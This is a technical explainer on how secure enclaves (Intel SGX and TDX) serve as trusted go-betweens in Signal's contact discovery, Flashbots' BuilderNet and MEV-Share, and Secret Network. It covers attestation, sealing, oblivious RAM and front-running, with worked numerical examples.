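# Secure enclaves as go-betweens in practice: Flashbots, Secret Network and Signal's contact discovery

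## What an enclave is and how three systems use one as a go-between

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner and operating system. Chip makers sell the feature mostly to companies that rent cloud servers and want to keep their data hidden from the provider. A few engineering teams instead use enclaves as go-betweens for parties who do not trust one another, and three of these systems handle real traffic. The messaging app Signal uses enclaves to find which of a user's phone contacts also have Signal. Flashbots, an organisation that builds trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, uses them to process pending trades. Secret Network, a blockchain launched in September 2020, uses them to run programs on data that the owners of the computers cannot read.

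### The ideal mediator

Cryptographers judge arrangements of this kind against an imaginary mediator who is perfectly honest. Each of n parties hands over a private input, x₁ to xₙ. The mediator computes a function that everyone agreed on beforehand,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (y₁, …, yₙ),

gives party i the output yᵢ, and forgets the rest. Party i ends up with yᵢ and anything that follows from yᵢ and xᵢ together. Nobody learns more than that, the mediator's owner included.

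A party can infer a lot from the output. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 120 for a business and the seller will accept 100 or more. If the agreed output is the midpoint, 110, the buyer can compute the seller's limit exactly, as 2 × 110 − 120 = 100. If the output is only whether a deal is possible, the buyer learns only that the seller's limit is 120 or lower. The mediator works correctly in both cases. How much the output reveals depends on the parties' choice of f, so better hardware would not reduce this leak.

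The parties can replace the mediator with a purely mathematical method, computing f jointly by exchanging encrypted messages, but such methods tend to be slow and use a lot of network traffic. *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017), which describes Signal's plans for matching address books, lists one such method, private set intersection, among the options that did not work for the purpose. Signal chose an enclave, which runs f on an ordinary server but prevents the server's owner from looking inside. Intel makes the two kinds of enclave that the three systems rely on: SGX, which isolates a single program, and TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

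### Isolation, measurement and sealed storage

The host, whoever controls the machine and the software around the enclave, can normally read everything in the machine's memory. An enclave prevents this with encryption and access control. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in TDX. Data is unencrypted only inside the processor package. The processor encrypts it before sending it to main memory, using a key that belongs to one virtual machine and never leaves the chip. Outside software that tries to read the protected memory gets zeros. If it writes to that memory, the processor marks the altered piece as poisoned the next time the virtual machine reads it, and the virtual machine shuts down.

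The host controls everything else, including the power switch, disks and network cable. Cheng and colleagues point out that TDX cannot guarantee availability, so the host can delay or drop a party's message, or refuse to run the mediator at all. TDX does not protect data that the virtual machine sends to the network through shared memory, so the program has to encrypt that data itself. The host can also watch which memory addresses an SGX program accesses, which sometimes reveals the data even though the contents stay encrypted.

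Hiding data in an enclave achieves little if the program inside sends a copy to the host, so the parties need to know which program is running. To identify it, the processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact code loaded into the enclave. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and colleagues, describes how this works in SGX. While the processor builds the enclave, it logs each memory page's contents, position and security settings. The measurement is the SHA-256 hash of the whole log, so changing even one byte of code changes the measurement.

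TDX has more to measure, because a virtual machine goes on loading software after it starts. One register holds a hash of the initial contents, chiefly the firmware. Four more registers start at zero and record what comes later, such as the operating system's kernel and its boot settings. Software can change these only by the rule

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new item),

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that loads late has no practical way to erase the trace of one that loaded before it.

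A measurement is a string of digits that means nothing until someone connects it to source code that people can read. Signal does this with a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published code and check that it produces the same measurement. BuilderNet, the network through which Flashbots and other operators assemble Ethereum blocks, does the same for its virtual machines and publishes a list of the measurements it allows, according to its *Verifiable system integrity*. Without this step the check is much weaker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual who used to work at Flashbots, gives the example of Google's cloud. Google signs the firmware it loads into customers' TDX machines but does not publish the source, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is Google's but can't tell what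 it does without reverse engineering it.

Enclave memory disappears when the program stops. For anything that has to survive a restart SGX offers sealing: the enclave encrypts the data with a key that only this enclave on this processor can obtain again, and leaves the encrypted file with the host. Intel (2016) explains that the key derives partly from a secret burned into the chip during manufacture, which Intel itself does not know. The developer chooses what else the key depends on:

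- If the key depends on the exact measurement, no other program can open the file. Neither can the next version of the same program, so every update loses the data.
- If the key depends on the identity of whoever signed the program, updates work smoothly. But then that signer can also release a new version that reads the old secrets and does something else with them.

For a mediator, the second option makes the developer one more party to trust. Sealing also doesn't stop the host from returning an old file in place of the current one. Anati and colleagues note that protection against such replays needs an additional service, such as a counter that only goes up. Of the three systems, Secret Network documents its use of sealing most plainly. In *Sealing*, it explains that each machine seals its enclave's signing key, and that the network does not use sealing for the inputs and outputs of its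 programs.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A measurement is useful to a remote party only if it comes with proof that a real enclave produced it. Remote attestation supplies that proof as a chain of signatures that begins with an Intel root key. Cheng and colleagues describe the chain for TDX, and the current form of SGX attestation works in much the same way.

1. When the owner sets up the server, software on it sends Intel a manifest that describes the processors, signed with keys derived from the hardware. Intel checks the manifest and issues a certificate for a signing key that belongs to this machine, the provisioning certification key.
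2. A small enclave that Intel wrote, the quoting enclave, generates a second key pair on the machine, the attestation key. Another Intel enclave uses the machine's certified key to sign the public half.
3. A client who wants to use the mediator sends it a random number. The mediator program asks the processor for a report, which contains the measurements and 64 bytes of the program's own choosing. The random number goes there. The processor adds an authentication code that only software on the same machine can check.
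4. The quoting enclave checks that code and then signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is the quote.
5. The client follows the signatures back from the quote to the attestation key, from there to the machine's certificate, and from the certificate to Intel. It checks that Intel has revoked none of these keys, that the machine has its security updates (Intel raises that bar after a break, in a process it calls TCB recovery), and that the random number is the one it sent.
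6. The client compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it sends its private input.

The random number stops a host from replaying an old quote. The host could still forward a genuine quote from an honest enclave while answering the client's connection from an ordinary program. To prevent this, the mediator generates an encryption key pair inside the enclave and puts a hash of the public key into those 64 bytes. The client encrypts to that key, and only the enclave that produced the quote can decrypt.

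SGX originally used a different scheme, which van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe in *SoK*. The client forwarded the quote to an Intel server, which checked the signature and reported back. The signature was a group signature, so a verifier could tell that a genuine Intel processor had signed, but not which one. This was good for PC owners' privacy but became awkward later, when people began to care a great deal about which machine they were talking to.

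Both schemes require everyone to trust Intel. Kisand and Randmets (2025) state in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that users must assume the hardware has no back door and that Intel acts honestly during attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the benefit as a separation of roles, with one company running the chip, another securing it, and the customer controlling the data. An enclave mediator therefore still depends on trusted people, but they are the chip maker and the program's developers instead of the server's owner. The hope is that neither has much reason to cheat in any particular deal.

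Intel has more power over attestation than over sealing, though. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the chip maker must know the attestation key, or the secret from which it is derived, to be able to certify that key. So Intel, or a government that compelled it, could in principle help to fake a quote. Opening a sealed file is harder, because part of the sealing key exists only in the chip.

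### SGX and TDX compared

With SGX, a developer splits an application in two and moves only the sensitive part into the enclave. Under Intel's development kit, the developer must also list every call that may cross the boundary in either direction. This is laborious, but it gives an auditor a short program and a complete list of those calls. With TDX, the developer protects an entire, more or less normal virtual machine, including Linux. Kisand and Randmets conclude that the trusted code is usually much larger and harder to audit, since there is no comparable list of the messages that a virtual machine can exchange with the outside. TDX also has no built-in sealing, so the developer has to store persistent secrets some other way.

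TDX offers more memory than SGX and is more convenient. The SGX enclaves that Signal worked with in 2017 had at most 128 megabytes of encrypted memory, too little for a list of all Signal's users. BuilderNet, which has to assemble complicated blocks quickly, runs all its builders in TDX. Signal's 2017 design and Secret Network use SGX.

A system that moves to TDX still depends on SGX. The TDX quoting enclave is itself an SGX enclave, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, and SGX has to be switched on for TDX attestation to work. The two also share a weakness on recent server chips. The older SGX for consumer processors mixed a changing value into the encryption at every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. Sakurai explains that current server chips dropped this, partly for speed. Identical data at the same address now produces identical ciphertext for as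 long as the key stays the same. This is of little use to remote attackers but greatly helps anyone who can clip a recording device between the processor and its memory.

### Three guarantees that people confuse

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that discussions of enclaves conflate three things. The first is confidential execution, which consists of isolation and memory encryption. The second is proof of what code is running, which comes from measurement and attestation. The third is proof of who holds the machine and protects it from tampering, which ordinary attestation does not provide.

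The same essay gives an example of this gap. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines, so anyone can download it and start it on a TDX server at home. The resulting quote looks exactly like one from a Google data centre, because the hardware is genuine and the measurements are correct. The client can't tell from the quote that the server is in a basement, where its owner can physically tamper with it.

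For years this seemed not to matter, because the purpose of an enclave was to hide data from the machine's owner. Cheng and colleagues, writing in 2023, still listed probing the memory bus among the attacks in TDX's threat model. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine and about $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys and forge quotes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that its product does not defend against such attacks. A client who accepts that position needs to know where the machine is, but the quote does not include its location.

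A custody endorsement, which is a verifiable statement of who physically holds a machine, would fill the gap. In Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner signs a certificate for an identifier unique to the machine, and a client checks that this identifier matches the one in Intel's own certificate. The tooling had not shipped when the Ritual author wrote, but according to Sakurai, Intel included it in its standard attestation software by September 2026. Sakurai's TEE Anchor takes the same approach and also covers AMD and Arm chips. In his tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on TDX and SGX.

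An endorsement only identifies who holds the machine, and whether that holder is suitable depends on the deal. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which designs an enclave service for auditing software without disclosing it, recommends a neutral third party with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud providers as candidates. The same reasoning applies to any mediator. A machine held by one of the negotiating parties is riskier than an identical machine held by someone with no stake in the deal, even though the two are equivalent in the formal security model.

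### Pending transactions and front-running

Two of the three systems, Flashbots and Secret Network, are used with blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of and extend one block of transactions at a time. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. When a user sends it a transaction, every node runs it and gets the same result. On Ethereum, anyone can read the contracts, inputs and balances. Secret Network runs its contracts inside enclaves so that node operators handle only encrypted inputs and state.

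A transaction takes effect only when somebody puts it into a block. Until then it waits, often in a public pool, and its place in the block can change what it is worth. For example, suppose an exchange contract holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. Alice sends an order to spend $250. If no other order comes before hers, the contract will end up with $1,250 and 800 tokens, and she will receive 200 tokens.

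A bot sees the waiting order and pays for an earlier place in the same block. It spends $250 and gets the 200 tokens Alice would have received. Alice's $250 then raises the contract's balance from $1,250 to $1,500 and lowers its token supply from 800 to about 667, so she gets about 133 tokens. The bot sells its 200 tokens back for about $346. Ignoring fees, it makes about $96, and Alice gets a third fewer tokens. Alice can protect herself somewhat by attaching a minimum to the order. If she refuses anything below 180 tokens, the bot can still spend about $60, push her down to exactly 180, and make about $30. To do this, the bot only needs to read the order, including the minimum, before the order executes.

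Traders call this form of front-running a sandwich. It is one kind of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit that can be made by choosing, adding or reordering the transactions in a block. Some MEV does the user no further harm. For example, if Alice's purchase leaves the token more expensive on one exchange than on another, a bot can trade right after her and profit from the difference without worsening her price.

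Ethereum's participants have specialised around this profit. Searchers run bots that look for profitable trades around pending transactions. Builders collect transactions from users and searchers, assemble them into a block, and bid to have it used. The proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add the next block, normally takes the highest bid. Traders call the stream of pending transactions order flow, and they have reason to be careful about who sees it. A user who sends an order privately to a builder avoids the public pool, but the builder can still read the order. Searchers have a similar problem, because a builder who sees their trade can copy it and leave them out. Users and searchers need the builder to process their transactions but don't want it to read them.

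### The three systems side by side

| | Signal contact discovery | Flashbots' BuilderNet | Secret Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who distrusts whom | Users distrust the Signal service | Users and searchers distrust the builders' operators and one another | Users distrust the node operators and one another |
| Private inputs | Phone numbers in an address book | Pending transactions and searchers' trades | Inputs to smart contracts, and the contracts' stored data |
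| Permitted output | Which contacts have Signal, for that user only | A finished block, which becomes public | Whatever the contract's code reveals, to whomever it names |
| Long-lived secrets | None needed for address books | Few: an order that makes it into a block is public from then on | The consensus seed, a master secret in every node's enclave |
| Who runs the hardware | Signal | Approved operators | Many node operators, with some control over who joins |
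| Enclave type | SGX | TDX | SGX |

The term "mediator" fits Signal only loosely, because the two parties are the user's app and the service, and the service also owns the machine. In the notation of the ideal mediator, x₁ is the user's address book, x₂ is the list of registered numbers, y₁ is their overlap, and y₂ is empty. The service supplies x₂, so the enclave doesn't need to hide that list from its host. It protects the user's address book from the service. moxie0 described the effect as almost like running the query on the user's own phone.

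BuilderNet comes closer to the ideal because it has many competing parties and an output that combines their inputs. Its secrets are also easier to keep, since an order that reaches a block needs to stay hidden only until then. Secret Network is the most general of the three and the most exposed. Its enclaves run any contract a developer uploads, so f is different for every contract, and even a user who trusts the hardware completely must find out what the contract reveals. Its data also has to stay private for years. van Schaik and colleagues report that the consensus seed is 32 bytes long. Anyone who obtained it could derive the keys to every contract on the network.

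The bottom rows of the table conflict. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that adding operators makes a network's results more reliable, because one honest operator who gets a different answer can raise the alarm. But adding operators who hold a secret makes it less safe, because an attacker can steal it from any of them. Secret Network admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud without individual approval, requires a whitelist entry or a vote for the others, and gives every machine it admits the same seed.

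## How Signal matches address books without reading them

Signal's contact discovery is the oldest of the three systems and has the narrowest job, which is to tell users which of their contacts have Signal. Several other messengers do this by uploading the user's whole address book. Signal prefers not to hold address books, because they show whom a person knows, and anyone who hacked the service or served it with a subpoena could get them.

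### Why hashing phone numbers fails

For years the app sent hashes in place of the numbers. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string and can't practically be run backwards. The server compared the hashes of a user's contacts with those of registered numbers. But an attacker can find the input behind a hash by trying every possible input, if there are few enough. *The Difficulty Of Private Contact Discovery*, by Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike (moxie0, 2014), put the number of possible phone numbers at roughly 10¹⁰. Mixing a different random value into each hash, the usual remedy for passwords, doesn't work here because two users with the same friend must produce the same hash.

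Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, later measured how little effort the attack takes. They went through the world's numbering plans, removed numbers that nobody can register, and ended up with about 118 billion possible mobile numbers. A single consumer graphics card hashed all of them with the SHA-1 function in about 65 seconds:

118,000,000,000 ÷ 65 ≈ 1.8 billion numbers per second.

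Reversing a million SHA-256 hashes at once took the researchers about 300 seconds. The SHA-1 run also covered a million hashes, so in both runs each contact took a third of a millisecond or less. An attacker who knows the user is American has only about 506 million numbers to try, which takes under a third of a second at the SHA-1 rate. Signal's account differs from that of Hagen and colleagues on which of the two functions the app used, but neither function would have protected anyone.

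### The alternatives that Signal rejected

The 2014 post describes several other methods. The simplest is to send the list of registered users to every phone and let the phone do the lookup. The list can be shrunk into a Bloom filter, a string of bits used to check whether a number is on the list, which occasionally gives a false match. For 10 million users, the filter would take up about 40 megabytes. If every phone refreshed it once a day, the server would have to send it 116 times a second, or about 4.6 gigabytes per second.

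Signal could have split the filter into buckets and let each phone download only the buckets it needed, but the requests would reveal which buckets a user's contacts fall into. moxie0 estimated that the average Android phone had about 5,000 synced contacts. To keep the download near 2 megabytes, each bucket could therefore cover only about 100 possible numbers. Many of those would be inactive or in places where the user is unlikely to know anyone, so the server could often infer the right one.

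Private information retrieval is a family of methods for fetching a record without the server learning which one. The server has to touch every record for every query, because if it skipped one it would know that the client had not asked for it. Most of the methods also did something expensive to each record. With one RSA operation (a slow step in public-key encryption) per record, 10 million users and 5,000 contacts, a single address book would cost

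10,000,000 × 5,000 = 50 billion operations.

Private set intersection computes the overlap of two lists without revealing the rest of either. It generally required sending data representing both full lists, which was unworkable for a phone when one list had 10 million entries.

All these objections are about efficiency, so better algorithms could in principle overcome them. *Mobile Private Contact Discovery* (2019) made some progress with a version of private set intersection that checked 1,000 contacts over a mobile connection in two seconds. But each phone first had to download about a gigabyte of data for a service with 2²⁸ (268 million) users, and the researchers thought the method still needed a lot of improvement.

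### How an ordinary lookup leaks from an enclave

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because the server can work on the actual phone numbers. But the host can still observe which memory addresses the enclave reads, and in an ordinary lookup those addresses depend on the contact being looked up.

Suppose the registered list has eight numbers, A to H in ascending order, in slots 1 to 8. A program that searches for G by binary search, the usual method, starts near the middle, at slot 4. G is larger than the number there, so the program reads slot 6 and then slot 7, where it finds G. The host sees reads of slots 4, 6 and 7. It supplied the list, so it knows without decrypting anything that slot 7 holds G.

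A hash table, which stores each record at a location computed from the record itself, leaks in the same way. The host can watch the enclave build the table. In 2017, moxie0 pointed out that a host that missed this step could submit phone numbers of its own and note where the enclave looks for them.

A host can observe an enclave's memory accesses in several ways. Because it controls the operating system, it can make every access trigger a fault, which reveals the address to within 4 kilobytes. Someone who attaches a device to the memory bus can see accesses to individual cache lines, the units (usually 64 bytes) in which a processor fetches data. In *EnigMap*, Tinoco, Gao and Shi (2023) also account for cache-timing attacks, in which the host runs its own program on the same processor and infers the enclave's accesses from the state of the shared cache.

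The defence is an oblivious algorithm, one whose pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing about the data it processes. The simplest one reads the entire list of registered users for every contact, even after it finds a match. With a billion users, this is far too slow.

### The 2017 design

Signal's first enclave service reversed the usual search by putting the users' contacts into a small table and then going through the list of registered users once for each batch of requests.

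1. Each app checks the enclave's attestation and sends its contacts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The host collects requests from many users and passes them to the enclave as a batch.
2. The enclave decrypts the requests and builds a hash table of all the contacts. Each bucket of the table has one cache line with room for 12 contacts and another for results. If the enclave wrote each contact straight into its bucket, the host would see which buckets were occupied. So the enclave takes the buckets one at a time and, for each, goes through every contact in the batch. A contact that belongs in the bucket goes into the next free slot. For any other contact, the enclave writes to a dummy slot in the same line. Every bucket receives the same number of writes.
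3. The enclave goes through all registered numbers. For each one it works out which bucket that number would be in and compares it with every contact there.
4. It then writes to the bucket's results line, whether or not it found a match.
5. At the end it assembles a list of matches for each user, again with a fixed pattern of accesses, and encrypts it. The host forwards the encrypted lists.

The host learns nothing new from the reads in step 3, even though the bucket the enclave reads depends on a phone number. That number comes from the registered list, which the host already has, so the host could have predicted the whole sequence of reads before anyone sent a request.

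The host still learns a little. If 13 registered numbers belong in the same bucket, the host knows that the batch doesn't contain all 13, because the bucket holds only 12. moxie0 accepted this, since the host learns nothing about whether any smaller group of them was in the batch.

Programmers must also avoid ordinary if-statements in these steps, because a host may be able to tell which branch the processor took. Instead, the program does the same work whether the condition is true or false, then selects the right result. *obliv-clang* (2026), which presents a C++ tool for writing such programs, describes the usual building block. This operation copies some bytes or leaves them unchanged depending on a secret condition, without revealing which it did.

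The scan takes about as long for one contact as for a thousand, so the design made sense only with large batches. But doubling the number of contacts roughly doubles the number of buckets and doubles the writes to each, so the work of building the table grows with the square of the batch size. Users also had to wait for a complete pass over the list.

Signal did not remove the old hashing method from its Android code until September 2020, according to Hagen and colleagues. When they surveyed eleven messengers in 2022, only Signal used an enclave for contact discovery, and most of the others still relied on hashing.

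### The 2022 design: oblivious RAM

gconnell (2022), in *Technology Deep Dive*, explains why Signal replaced the scan. Processor time in an enclave costs money, and Signal is a nonprofit that lives on donations. It was planning to let people use Signal without showing their phone numbers, which meant a larger database. And because the scan was so slow, the engineers had to surround it with complicated code for batching requests and running them in parallel.

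The replacement uses oblivious RAM (ORAM), a layer between a program and its memory. The program asks for a record in the normal way, and the layer fetches it through a series of reads and writes that look random from outside. In 2017, moxie0 considered Path ORAM, the best-known practical version, but rejected it because it worked best with a small number of large records, while Signal had an enormous number of tiny ones. The variants meant for such data did not scale well. By 2022 there were better academic systems to learn from, and gconnell credits two, Oblix and Snoopy. The hardware had also improved. Signal named the new service after Ice Lake, a generation of Intel server chips. Tinoco and colleagues report that most chips with the newer SGX offer 64 gigabytes of enclave memory, and a few offer 512, compared with the old limit of 128 megabytes.

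Path ORAM keeps its records in a binary tree, where each node is a bucket with room for a few records. A table called the position map assigns every record to a random leaf, and the record may be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf. A small array called the stash holds records that don't currently fit in the tree.

Here is a tree for the eight numbers from before, with one record per bucket to keep it small. A dash marks an empty bucket.

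```
root                         H
                     -               E
                 -       F       D       -
leaf buckets   C   -   A   -   G   B   -   -
leaf number    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

The position map reads A→3, B→6, C→1, D→6, E→8, F→3, G→5, H→2. The program now asks for D.

1. The position map gives leaf 6. The enclave reads the four buckets on the path from the root to leaf 6 and puts their contents, H, E, D and B, into the stash.
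2. It goes through the whole stash, so that the host can't tell which entry it wanted, and picks out D.
3. It assigns D to a new leaf at random, say leaf 3, and updates the position map.
4. It writes the same four buckets again, starting at the leaf and putting each record as deep as its own path allows. This step is called eviction. B returns to leaf 6. The next bucket up stays empty, since none of the remaining records belongs below it. E returns to the bucket above that. H and D could both go into the root, but there is room for only one. H goes in and D stays in the stash.

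If the program accesses D again, the position map gives leaf 3. The enclave reads the path to leaf 3, which brings H, F and A into the stash, and finds D already there. It assigns D another random leaf, say 7. This time all four blocks fit on the path, with A in leaf 3, F in the bucket above it, H one level higher, and D in the root.

The host has seen one access to path 6 and another to path 3. It can't tell that both were for the same record, because the enclave chose each leaf at random, revealed it once, and then replaced it. The writes don't reveal D's new leaf either, since the enclave always writes the path it has just read. With one-record buckets, records often get stuck in the stash, so real systems use larger buckets. Tinoco and colleagues use four records per bucket.

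Path ORAM normally encrypts every bucket afresh each time it writes it, so that even unchanged buckets look different. The memory encryption on recent server chips doesn't do this. Unless the program adds its own encryption, a physical attacker recording the memory bus could see that only one of the four buckets changed in the first lookup, which they couldn't learn from the addresses alone.

### The position map, the stash and shards

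The position map has an entry for every record, so looking something up in it could leak as much as the original search. *obliv-clang* gives the two standard solutions. The enclave can read through the whole map each time, which is fine for eight records, or keep the map in a second, smaller Path ORAM. This second ORAM needs its own position map, which can be stored the same way, and so on until the last map is small enough to scan. If each block holds 16 positions, a billion positions fit into about 62 million blocks, whose own positions fit into about 4 million, and three more rounds bring this down to about a thousand. A position only has to stay secret until the enclave has read it from the map, because the enclave then reads that path in plain view.

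The stash needs similar care. Path ORAM was designed for a trusted computer that nobody could watch and that stored its data on somebody else's server. In Signal's case, the enclave and its stored data are both on the host's machine. Tinoco and colleagues therefore require the code that searches the stash and decides where each record goes to be oblivious as well.

Every access rearranges the tree, so two accesses to the same tree can't safely run at once. Signal can divide its database into separate parts, called shards, that different workers search in parallel. The enclave must then hide which shard a contact is in. One general way is to send every shard the same number of requests, including dummies.

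### What the change saved

With eight records, Path ORAM takes more work than a full scan, which needs only 8 reads. A binary search takes up to four steps, and the enclave should always do all four, or the host could learn something from the number. Each step reads four buckets and writes four, for a total of 32 accesses. But each time the list doubles, the scan takes twice as long, while the search needs only one more step and each path gets only one bucket longer.

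gconnell does the sum for a billion users. The search takes about 30 steps, and each step reads and writes about 30 buckets:

30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 accesses, against 1,000,000,000 for the scan.

The resulting figure of about 555,000 times less work overstates the new method's advantage. The calculation leaves out the position map and, as gconnell says, the considerable work of deciding where each record should go. It also counts a full scan for a single contact, although the 2017 service shared each scan among a batch. Signal's published code allowed up to 8,192 queries in a batch. Path ORAM would need about 14.7 million accesses for that many, so the reduction for a full batch is closer to 68-fold, not counting the work of building the hash table.

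gconnell gives no response times and no number of servers. The figures that people quote come from outside Signal. The conference slides of Tinoco and colleagues put the service at 500 servers in 2017 and 6 in 2022, and Shi, in *Oblivious RAM*, gives the same numbers in a talk. Shi is one of the three researchers behind EnigMap, so this is really a single source, though a well-informed one. A reduction of about 83 times is at least in the same range as the estimate for full batches.

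### EnigMap's measurements

Tinoco, Gao and Shi set out to test moxie0's view that a batched scan beats ORAM in practice. In April 2022 they sent Signal a draft of their paper, hoping to persuade it to switch to Path ORAM. Signal launched its new service that August. The three researchers describe their project and Signal's as independent.

Their system, EnigMap, also keeps its records in a Path ORAM tree, but it is designed to reduce how often data has to be moved into the enclave. When the database doesn't fit in enclave memory, the enclave has to fetch encrypted pages of about 4 kilobytes from outside. On their test machine, swapping a page took 46 to 66 times as long as moving the same amount of data within the enclave. EnigMap therefore stores neighbouring parts of the tree on the same page. If a page holds three levels, a path of 30 buckets crosses 10 pages, while a simple level-by-level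 layout could need almost 30. EnigMap also doesn't need a separate position map, because its records form a search tree in which each record stores the current leaves of the two records below it. At each step of a search, the enclave can read where to go next from the current record.

The researchers downloaded Signal's 2017 code and ran both systems on the same machines. The table gives EnigMap's speed relative to the scan.

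| Queries in a batch | 268 million entries, older SGX | 4.3 billion entries, newer SGX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 times faster | 130,000 times faster |
| 10 | 1,500 | 13,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 130 |

EnigMap's advantage shrinks as batches grow because it handles queries one by one, while the scan serves the whole batch together. The exact factors are a bit uncertain, since another passage of the same paper gives a range of 5.5 to 5,500 for the smaller database. The database sizes at which EnigMap overtakes the scan may be more useful: about 16,000 entries for single queries and about 34 million for batches of 1,000. For the maximum batch of 8,192, the scan remained faster up to about 512 million entries. So moxie0's choice in 2017 was reasonable for a service with tens of millions of numbers, if it could fill its batches. It became a bad choice as the list grew, and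 it was always bad for users who arrived when few others were making queries.

EnigMap's speed advantage over Signal's 2022 system is much smaller. The paper calls the two comparable in speed, while the slides put EnigMap two to four times ahead. The two systems also differ in what they hide. According to Tinoco and colleagues, Signal's enclave uses a hash table inside Path ORAM rather than binary search. When two phone numbers map to the same place in the table, the enclave tries further places until it finds the right one. To hide how many tries a contact took, it always makes as many as the number that needs the most. That maximum reveals something about the list of registered numbers but nothing about the query.

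Signal can accept this because its host already has the list. A mediator between a buyer and a seller could not, because both inputs are secret. Tinoco and colleagues estimate that hiding the database as well would make Signal's method 10 to 100 times slower. EnigMap hides both, and *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025) still compares a new design against it as the state-of-the-art ORAM for enclaves.

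### What runs today

Signal has retired the 2017 service and points developers to the Ice Lake version, according to a notice from its code repository that the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Signal's *CDSI (Contact Discovery Service on Icelake)* describes the newer version as a Java program on the host and C code in the enclave. The Java program handles connections and limits how often each user can query the service, since otherwise anyone could submit every possible phone number and learn who has Signal.

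The host loads the registered numbers from Signal's account database and then follows a stream of updates. If the enclave restarts, it can get the list from the host again, so it doesn't need sealed storage. The rebuild may be slow, though. EnigMap needed 9.5 hours to set up a database of 67 million entries, and 80 hours when it inserted them one at a time.

Signal has also changed the app's side of attestation by adding Intel's newer, certificate-based scheme for this service, according to the *Releases* page for its client library.

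The service runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Signal controls the software around the enclave but not the machines, so anyone at Signal who wanted to attach a recording device to the memory bus would first have to get into a Microsoft data centre. In 2026 CyberInsider also covered two flaws in the enclave code, which Signal has since patched.

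## How Flashbots sells access to pending transactions without publishing them

A trader like Alice, whose order the bot sandwiched in the earlier example, can sell the chance to trade right after her and profit from the price gap she leaves. This trade, called a backrun, does her no harm, so she may as well allow it and take a share of the profit. But a searcher needs to know what she is trading to find the best backrun, and can also use that information to trade ahead of her.

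An auction can limit misuse by giving searchers worse information. MEV Blocker, a competitor to Flashbots, removes details such as the minimum a trader will accept and mixes in fake orders, so that anyone who misuses the data can't be sure what they are attacking. Flashbots' own auction, MEV-Share, withholds most of the order. Since 2024 Flashbots has also tried showing the searcher's bot much more information while keeping the bot in an enclave with very few ways to send anything out.

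### MEV-Share

Flashbots introduced MEV-Share in April 2023. A sale works like this:

1. Alice enters the address of Flashbots Protect, a private submission service, in her wallet's settings. Her wallet now sends signed orders to Flashbots instead of the public pool.
2. Flashbots publishes a few facts about the order, called hints. By default, according to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*, these are the order's hash and, for the common types of exchange, which pool of tokens it trades in and the fact that it is a swap.
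3. Searchers write trades to go directly behind hers. Each sends a bundle, a list of transactions to execute together, in which the hash stands in for the order the searcher can't see. Flashbots' *JSON-RPC Endpoints* gives the format. The searcher's bid is the fee it will pay if the bundle gets into a block.
4. Flashbots matches the hash to the real order. The builder simulates the competing bundles, takes the one that pays best, and discards any that conflict with it.
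5. If the block is accepted, the builder returns part of the searcher's fee to Alice. Her default share is 90%, and the other 10% goes to the block's proposer.

Users can change how much of a transaction they share. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* describes a maximum-privacy option, which shares only the transaction's hash and will very likely reduce the refund, and a maximum-refund option, which also shares the contract, the function called, and its inputs. For a swap, the inputs generally include the amount being traded and the minimum the user will accept in return, which is the information a sandwich bot's operator wants.

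To put numbers on the default, take the exchange from the earlier example. It held $1,000 and 1,000 tokens until Alice spent $250, and now holds $1,250 and 800 tokens. Suppose a second exchange with the same formula still has $1,000 and 1,000 tokens. A searcher can buy tokens there and sell them on the first exchange. Ignoring trading fees, the profit depends on how many it moves:

| Tokens moved | Cost on the second exchange | Received on the first | Profit |
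|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $52.63 | $73.53 | $20.90 |
| 100 | $111.11 | $138.89 | $27.78 |
| 150 | $176.47 | $197.37 | $20.90 |
| 200 | $250.00 | $250.00 | $0 |

The best choice is 100, which leaves both exchanges with 900 tokens and the same price. Say one searcher moves 50 tokens and bids $18, while another moves 100 and bids $25. The builder takes the second bundle. Alice gets her 200 tokens and a refund of 0.9 × $25 = $22.50. The proposer gets $2.50 and the winning searcher keeps $2.78. If only the first searcher had bid, Alice's refund would have been $16.20.

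The 90% is a share of what the winning searcher pays, so the amount depends on competition. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output*, from October 2026, gives the same default and notes that it doesn't guarantee a payout. Many orders create no opportunity worth bidding for. Privacy can also delay an order, because about one Ethereum block in ten contains no private transactions. Flashbots tries to get an order included for 25 blocks, roughly five minutes, and then drops it unless the user has chosen to fall back on the public pool.

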